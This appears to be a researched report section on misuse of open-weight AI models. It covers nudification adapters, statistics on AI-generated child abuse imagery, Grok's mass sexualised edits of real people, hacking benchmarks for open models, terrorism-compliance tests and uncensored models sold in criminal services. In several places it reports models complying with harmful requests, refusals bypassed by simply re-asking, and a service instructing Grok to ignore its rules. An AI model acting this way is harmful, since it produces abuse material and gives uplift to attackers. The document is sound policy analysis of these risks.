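The study is strong evidence that thousands of people published models of others with no sign of consent. It is weaker evidence that most of those models were for sexual images. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. The study also can't show how many images people made, because one download might lead to no images or to thousands, and one person might download dozens of models. Its count leaves out models that their makers kept private.

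During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image models. The paper discloses this, and the counts come from public data that others could check at the time. The counts are for the end of 2024, before Civitai banned models of real people.

### Nudification tools on Hugging Face

The supply continued after the ban on one site. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one Hugging Face user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics. The targets included a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet, a prominent woman in the White House, sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of the country's most senior judges. Many of the targets were women on the political right. None of the files had an age check.

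Transformer had to guess less about intent than the Oxford researchers did, because the filenames showed that the adapters were for use with a model used mainly for pornography. It sent Hugging Face the links and named only one of the political figures, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had already spoken publicly about such images. Most of the uploaders it had identified a year earlier still had accounts, although Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their files. The investigation establishes that the tools were available and easy to find, but not how many people used them.

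A month later, the European watchdog AI Forensics supplied some evidence on use. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the audit that found moderation in only 3% of the image tools, examined Spaces, which are web pages on Hugging Face where anyone can run a model without installing it. The researchers also asked nine leading models behind the image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

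They then set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a child.

Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, nearly the reverse of what Hawkins and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the tools. People publish adapters that strangers will want, which favours celebrities. An editing tool needs only one photograph, so the target can be a classmate or a colleague. Counts of published models therefore leave out much of the abuse of ordinary people.

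The 73% figure is uncertain because an AI model classified the requests and people checked only a subset. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. However, users who received an error may have reworded their requests and tried again, which would inflate the figure. The researchers also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

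Hugging Face runs these Spaces on its own website, so it could filter the requests. If it did, many of the people who typed them into a free web page would probably not bother to run the model at home.

### Abuse images in the training data

Developers trained some open image models on data that included child abuse images. LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION, listed links to almost six billion pictures on the web, with captions. Stability AI and its partners trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

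In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. He mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so he did not have to look at the pictures. This method misses images that nobody has catalogued, and many of the links were already dead, so the true number was probably higher.

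Thiel thought the images had probably influenced the models, but he did not claim that they explained the models' ability to produce abuse material. Removing the illegal images was necessary for the sake of the children in them, but it could not remove that ability, because a model can also get it by combining what it learned from lawful pictures.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Around the same time, the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on the original data. Others had already copied the model, and Hawkins and colleagues found it on Hugging Face with more than 3 million downloads a month. The cleaned dataset helped developers who were training new models, but it did not change the existing ones.

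### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The best regular figures on AI-generated abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to find and assess such material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) says this was 14% more than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 in 2024.

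| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | about 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in this count |

The newest figure is from October 2026. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) adds that this count covers only still images. The comparison is accurate, but 2025 was a low year for stills. The 2024 total, minus its 13 videos, was about 7,000 images, more than in the first half of 2026. At the current pace, the 2026 total would still exceed 12,000, well above either previous year.

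The increase in videos is much larger. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

AI material still appears in only a small share of reports of child sexual abuse imagery. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), 491 reports to the IWF in 2025 contained realistic AI material, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds at 312,030, so about one in 600 involved AI. A single report can contain one image or many.

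These figures count the material analysts found, not all that people made, because analysts can't see most of what is on private machines and encrypted channels. The figures also don't show how many children were affected, since some creators produce large sets depicting the same child, as IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes. Analysts may also mistake some AI images for photographs, because they can sometimes recognise a fake only if they know the child and know that the event never happened.

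Where analysts recorded the child's sex, 97% of the images in 2025 showed girls. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 98% for the first half of 2026. Most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13, and IWF says some were under two.

Many of the images have a real victim. The IWF has found adapters that offenders trained on pictures of a woman now in her twenties, whose abuse ended when she was eight. Anyone with one of these adapters can make new images of her as a child. Some people argue that wholly synthetic images harm nobody, or that they might keep offenders away from real material. The IWF says there is no evidence that they keep offenders away.

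Children themselves also report faked images. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 such reports to the British service Report Remove in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may come from ordinary editing software. American figures are even harder to interpret because, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), many of the AI-linked reports do not establish what part AI played.

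### How good the evidence on open models is

Casper and colleagues write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. One source they cite, the Oxford study, does not support the claim, because Hawkins and colleagues did not study child abuse images and found no models on Civitai for realistic pictures of children.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models "the tool of choice" for these offenders, and its analysts see them share model files and training material on dark web forums. One forum they examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified victims. Analysts have also seen offenders warn each other away from services that run on a company's servers, including xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine. Some forums ban people who try to use these services. The offenders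 fear that a company could keep records and identify them.

This evidence is persuasive about people on those forums, who have a strong reason to want a model that nobody can monitor. But the IWF does not say what share of its 8,029 images and videos came from open models, and often could not know, because users can remove the information that identifies the software. People who use a phone app and never visit a forum are also less likely to appear in this evidence. Open models are probably the main tool for committed offenders who want child abuse images, but there is no good estimate of the percentage of images made with them.

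### Grok and other services

The largest known episode of sexualised image editing took place on a closed service. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok made over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

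Those figures can't be compared directly with the IWF's. The IWF counts only images that its analysts judge criminal, while the campaign group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, many of which are legal. The group also did not examine the requests, so it could not say how many of the people had consented. In January 2026, the IWF said it had found criminal images of children whose makers claimed to have used Grok, so not every offender avoids company servers.

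Even with a large discount, the episode shows how much abuse a closed service can produce when its owner sets weak limits. Users needed no graphics card, adapter or knowledge of models, and they had a ready audience. On 9 January xAI limited the feature on X to paying customers, and within a week it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still did so. xAI was slow to act, but it had the means to stop the abuse throughout, which Stability AI did not have for Stable Diffusion once the weights were released.

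Most people who make fake nude images of a classmate probably never handle a model file. In a Spanish case from 2023 that the IWF describes, 20 girls came forward as victims of a "nudify" app, and police linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. More than 80% of the people arrested after a much larger wave of abuse in South Korean schools in 2024 were teenagers. Nudify apps run the model for the user. Their operators rarely say which model they use, and some probably use open ones, so the harm can't be divided neatly between open and closed models. The evidence that open models contribute heavily is strongest for child abuse images made by committed offenders and for adapters that repeatedly reproduce one person, and much weaker for quick edits of a single photograph.

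### Whom the laws bind

Older laws mostly cover people who share an image. Newer ones also cover people who make it and, in a few places, the tools they use.

| Law | Whom it binds | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, including fakes, and platforms that host them | Yes. The criminal part applied from May 2025 and the removal duty from May 2026 |
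| UK offences on intimate images | People who share or create fake intimate images of adults without consent | Yes |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | People who make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed for this purpose | Yes, according to press reports of October 2026 |
| UK ban on nudification tools | People who supply the tools | Passed, but awaiting implementation in June 2026 |
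| EU ban on nudification systems | Companies that offer such systems or omit reasonable safeguards, and users who make the images | Due to apply from 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. An adapter trained to depict a woman is not itself an image, so the Act gives her no clear right to have it deleted from Hugging Face. In June, Transformer found that neither the US nor the UK had an explicit ban in force on distributing such tools.

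The British offence on child abuse image generators covers the tools themselves and carries up to five years in prison. It could apply to someone who trains an adapter for this purpose, a person who keeps one on a private disk, and perhaps a site that knowingly supplies it. It would not normally apply to the developer of a general image model, which was not designed for abuse. That limit is sensible, but it leaves developers free to release models that others can easily adapt. The UK is also allowing approved bodies such as the IWF to test whether models can produce these images. Previously, testers risked committing a crime themselves if a model generated an illegal image.

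The European ban goes further because it covers both systems designed for abuse and systems that lack reasonable safeguards. It would probably cover a public Space that undresses people on request, but it might not cover a file of weights if courts treat the file as a model rather than a system. When Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote, EU member governments still had to formally adopt the package. A separate European proposal to criminalise models made for child abuse images was still under negotiation in March, and in October the IWF was still pressing the EU to act.

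The United States has no federal offence specifically covering tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors can charge a person who produces the images, under child abuse law if they show a real child and under obscenity law if they don't. But a federal district court has ruled that the constitution may protect private possession of wholly synthetic images. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a user can run an open model on their own computer without sending the images to anyone.

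Legal measures have shown little sign of effect so far. US law enforcement has seized several sites that host sexual deepfakes, according to jitendra.co's summary of reporting by WIRED magazine, but the seizures remove finished images, not the models. The IWF's latest count ends in June 2026, too early to show any change from the British offence on image generators. A fall in that count would also be hard to interpret, because offenders who move from public forums to private channels are no longer counted, even if they make just as many images.

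## Crime, cyberattacks and terrorism with uncensored language models

Harm from language models is harder to document than harm from image models. Researchers have measured fairly precisely how well open language models hack, and less precisely what the models agree to do when asked to help with a crime. There is much less evidence of what criminals have actually done with them, and many of the best documented cases involve closed services. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, because a capable model may refuse, a willing one may give useless answers, and a model that is both may have few criminal users.

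### Hacking tests

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. It based this on two kinds of test, which it reported in July 2026. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded novice, and eight would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

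The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model worked without human help, and AISI averaged its progress over ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek's gap on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the published range describes only the best open model.

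AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The open models were cheaper to run. An attempt on the network that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average cost was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts are of little use if the model gets stuck each time. These costs are based on the prices that developers advertise for their own hosted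 services. A criminal who wants to leave no records with a provider has to pay for hardware instead.

AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the network test overstates every model's ability, because nobody defends the network and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up. But AISI warned that this trend did not show whether they would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

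### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match that jump. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the hosted version in July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

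They also used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack. The most serious exploits let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never produced one, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes tested the American closed models with their external safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and a criminal with a normal account would get less help from the closed models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

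K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them would take at least 18 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. Few people have that much hardware at home, but a criminal group could rent it. Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, worries that a company in a permissive country could remove such a model's refusals and sell access to anyone.

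GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published after a delay, came much closer to the April models. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai published that comparison itself, and also reported that GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the Argentine web host Donweb. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3's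 weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they add that defenders can use the same abilities.

Testers who do not compete with Z.ai also rated the model highly. CAISI had already ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model. Counting an attack as completed after one success is generous, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. The standard is reasonable only for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

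The most concrete result involves the Firefox browser, where the corrected code for a flaw can become public before the update reaches users. A skilled attacker can study the correction, work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the work as a controlled test in which the model acted autonomously, so it is evidence of the model's ability and not of an attack on real users. The result suggests that software makers should deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which would also help against attackers using closed models.

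### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI, which ran the Firefox test, has also measured how far open models trail closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Epoch's page *Open-weight models* gives an estimate for general ability from May 2026. The newest figures, also for general ability, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

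| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The leading ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

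Some of the difference comes from when each count ends. Raschka counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score up to the current date. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December. AISI counts from one release to the other, so the 64-day figure is the one comparable with its estimate.

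The estimates also cover different skills. Open models may be further behind in hacking than in general ability, which would fit the jump that closed models made in April. But the hacking and general estimates also use different models and dates, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the skill itself. The two hacking estimates also differ in models and dates, and their ranges overlap, so the higher October range is not good evidence that the gap has started to widen again.

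The estimated gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that training on public questions, whether deliberate or accidental, has helped open models more than closed ones. If so, public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

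Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The defenders Anthropic selected had access to Mythos Preview in April, which gave them months to prepare before anyone could download GLM-5.3, more time than companies outside the scheme had.

A model that is only months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable. K3 was less than a year behind them, but on ExploitBench it took full control in none of 41 cases, while they did so in about half.

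### What models agree to do

Refusals barely hindered these hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Terrorism requests test a model's willingness to help with harm more clearly than hacking requests do, because there are far fewer good reasons to help plan an attack.

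In a pilot reported in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 language models, 23 open-weight and four closed, with requests covering 26 of the 152 ways it had listed that terrorists could misuse AI. It sent each model one written request at a time, used no tricks, and did not try again after a refusal. It graded nearly 2,500 answers.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers they warned that the request was dangerous and then fulfilled it, so counting warnings would overstate their safety. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with around two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents or running operations autonomously, apparently because developers had trained hardest on the questions they expected.

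Testers made the same technical request while admitting harmful intent, giving no reason, or claiming to be researchers. Compliance was 17% when the user admitted harmful intent and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. A real attacker has good reason to lie, so 42% is probably the better estimate of how often a model would comply with an attacker's first request. The right rate is harder to determine, because a model can't check who is asking, and one that refuses everyone who studies terrorism is no use to groups like Tech Against Terrorism.

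A model can comply with a request without helping much if the user could have found the same information online. Researchers call the extra help uplift. To estimate it, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all the answers gave real help beyond what the search had found with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. Fifteen of the 27 models did so at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on.

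The comparison is useful because people usually claim that "it's all on the internet anyway" without checking. But the result depends on how good the searches were, and a patient person with access to a library might find more than the agent did. "At least once" also describes a model's worst answer out of about 90, not its usual behaviour. On the other hand, the test may understate the risk because it covers only single answers. Hadley argues that for someone who is radicalising alone, the encouragement in a long conversation may matter more than any one fact, and the pilot did not measure that.

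Whether an unmodified model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. The exact ranking deserves little weight because, with about 90 answers per model, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The four closed models tested are also too few to represent closed AI in general. Still, the results show that an open developer can train a model to refuse terrorists about as well as a leading closed developer can.

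Two of the 27 were open models that other people had modified and put on well-known hosting sites. These did much worse, complying with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### Uncensored models in criminal services

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest study of who uses such models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Testing every model on Hugging Face would have taken far too long, so they used information about how models were made to infer which were uncensored. If a model's published details showed that its maker had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers, the new model was probably uncensored too. They started with 1,218 models they had already labelled, drew a graph connecting 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, and trained a program to infer labels for the other models from these connections. The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored.

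The labels look accurate. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models, chosen at random, and all of them were uncensored, which makes an error rate above about 4% unlikely. But the "uncensored" models include Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral AI's official base model, which never had refusal training. It is the most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads. People all over the world have used it to build ordinary products, so its download count doesn't measure demand from criminals.

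To find actual uses, the team searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications, 52 of which ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 applications on GitHub, far fewer than 10a Labs later counted there, and 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums.

Most of the GitHub applications offered uncensored chat. The web applications ranged from erotic role-play and storytelling to help with hacking and malicious code. Lin and colleagues class all of these as cybercrime. Some of the sexual material involved children and is very serious, but the label, like 10a Labs' "malicious" category, can also cover lawful erotica. One of the 52, the companion service Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all had paid, it would have earned about $280,000 a month.

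The web applications broke the licences of at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind them. There is little other direct evidence of how well licences restrain people who build such services.

The forums provide the clearest evidence of criminal intent. Experienced members taught newcomers to build their own versions of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals sell to each other, and shared the scripts to do it. An open model gives them a cheap substitute for a subscription. But there were only 32 listings, and they show only that people were interested in committing crimes.

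Criminal services have always used some closed models as well as open ones. *Malla*, the earlier study of such services, examined 212 of them and identified eight underlying models, including OpenAI's closed Davinci models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two newer chatbots on sale under the WormGPT name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the other sent customers' requests to xAI's closed model Grok with instructions to ignore its rules.

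### Documented plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures do not separate open models from closed ones. Some of the deaths might also have happened without the AI, since an attacker may have asked a chatbot something that made no difference.

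Several public cases, from terrorism and from cybercrime, do identify the model.

| Case | Model | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | An AI chat program that prosecutors did not name | Unknown |
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open |
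| Data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Closed |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Claude | Closed |

In the Las Vegas case, police said the driver had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the information in the answers was already public and came with warnings. Anthropic discovered the two Claude cases on its own service, banned the accounts and published its findings. It attributed the espionage to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

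The Ukrainian case is the clearest one involving an open model. Ukraine's national cyber-response team found malware that used a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write its commands, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. Even this case had little to do with uncensored models, because the malware used Alibaba's official release. It also reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, where a company could have cut off its access.

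None of these cases shows a model with its restrictions removed running on private hardware during a serious attack. Such attacks may be rare, or the model may go unnoticed. Anthropic found its cases because it could see the requests, and police can ask OpenAI for records, but a person who runs a model at home leaves evidence only on their own machine. The known cases must therefore overstate the share of attacks that involve closed services, perhaps by a lot.

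In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the model's first year, because investigators often take months to understand a break-in and may never learn which model the attackers used.

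Researchers also disagree about whether terrorists want this technology. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley agrees with most of this but concludes the opposite, because a model stripped of its restrictions and run on a private machine is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no provider can watch it. He is right about small models. The most capable open models need a rack of expensive processors. For now, someone working alone has to choose between a model that is easy to run privately and one near the frontier, though a hosted service selling a stripped frontier model would remove the need to choose.

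### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the four-to-seven-month gap may not hold for biology. Tech Against Terrorism's result for 15 of 27 models can't be used to judge biology alone, because it combines biological weapons with explosives, which are much easier to make. OpenAI learned more by attacking gpt-oss. It found that a determined attacker could bring an open model close to the company's closed model o3 on biology questions, though growing and spreading a pathogen takes more than answering questions.

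In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major attack has happened and ask which decisions led to it. They consider cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and look for mistakes that AI developers, distributors and governments might make. Leading developers and government institutes already treat such an attack as a credible concern. The paper offers two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may occur. These are more useful than a general warning, but they can't be scored until an attack happens, and in October 2026 the paper still treated the first major one as a future event.

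## How a few people can cause large harm, and how much of it open models add

Most people who download an uncensored model probably never hurt anyone with it. A small minority can still do a lot of damage, because only one person has to remove a model's restrictions and everyone else can use the result. If the work took a skilled person 20 hours and 5,000 people downloaded the model, that would be less than 15 seconds of work per user.

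Running a model is also cheap. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes how a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. DeepSeek V4-Pro searched the literature and wrote a report in under four minutes for $0.05. Kimi K3, on its highest setting, took 27 minutes and cost $0.99. An expert gave both reports 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5, whose report cost $2.15. One question isn't enough to rank the models, and the researcher used a paid online service instead of private hardware. But at these prices, cost would hardly limit how many questions someone asks.

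A script can send requests to the model, so the user doesn't have to type them. A fraudster who can write 20 personal messages a day by hand could use a script to produce 20,000 overnight. The fraudster is then limited by the tasks the script can't do, such as collecting the money.

### Four numbers behind the added harm

The harm that a model adds in a year is roughly

*N* × *a* × Δ*p* × *D*

*N* is the number of people willing to attempt a particular kind of harm, and *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year. Δ*p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model minus the chance without it. *D* is the damage from each success, measured in a unit such as dollars, victims or deaths. Because these four numbers are multiplied together, a model that doesn't raise the chance of success adds no harm, however many people want to misuse it.

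This formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. If the model also attracts new people or lets each person try more often, the added harm has to be calculated as the total harm with the model minus the total harm without it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. AI increased expected losses in seven of them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across all scenarios, though attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1.

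The totals deserve little trust. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and for the rest Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate security experts. In the scenario that both estimated, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Two invented examples

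All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Abusive images | Engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 10,000 | 100 |
| Attempts per person per year | 50 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 20% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 80% | 0.03% |
| Damage per success | 1 image | 500,000 deaths |
| Added harm per year | 300,000 images | 1,000 deaths on average |

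In the first example, the number of attempts matters most. People who had to edit photographs by hand might make two attempts a year instead of 50. They would produce 10,000 × 2 × 0.2 = 4,000 images without the model and 10,000 × 50 × 0.8 = 400,000 with it. The extra attempts account for a factor of 25 in that hundredfold increase, and the better chance of success accounts for a factor of four.

The number of attempts and the number of people making them are among the hardest things to estimate, because private use leaves no record. The estimated increase in harm also depends on whether we count images or victims. Suppose each person targets two victims, with or without the model. Without it, about 4,000 victims would appear in an image, and with it nearly all 20,000 would. The number of images rises a hundredfold, but the number of victims rises only fivefold. Further images of the same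 person also do harm, but probably less than the first.

In the epidemic example, ten attempts a year with a tiny chance of success matter mainly because each success would kill half a million people. The average of 1,000 deaths a year is a little misleading, because it represents one extra epidemic every 500 years and no extra deaths in between. The change in the chance of success is the most uncertain number, because nobody has enough historical data to tell 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000. If the true change were ten times smaller or larger, the average would be 100 or 10,000 deaths a year.

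Serious estimates are also very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause with engineered viruses. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Eleven reviewers gave similar central estimates, also with wide ranges.

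The number of willing people matters more as an attack gets easier. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, assumes that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. A powerful actor is the likelier culprit when an attack takes many steps, but a weak one quickly becomes likelier as the number of steps falls. An AI model that removes a few steps could therefore change who is most likely to be behind an attack, as well as how often attacks succeed.

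### The marginal-risk framework

Righetti's estimate is for AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from releasing weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for isolating that part. It defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The paper applies the framework to two kinds of misuse.

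| Step | Fake sexual images of real people | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter photographs of people they know or of public figures | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to attack |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Photo editors and face-swapping tools existed, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images | Attackers already had automated tools |
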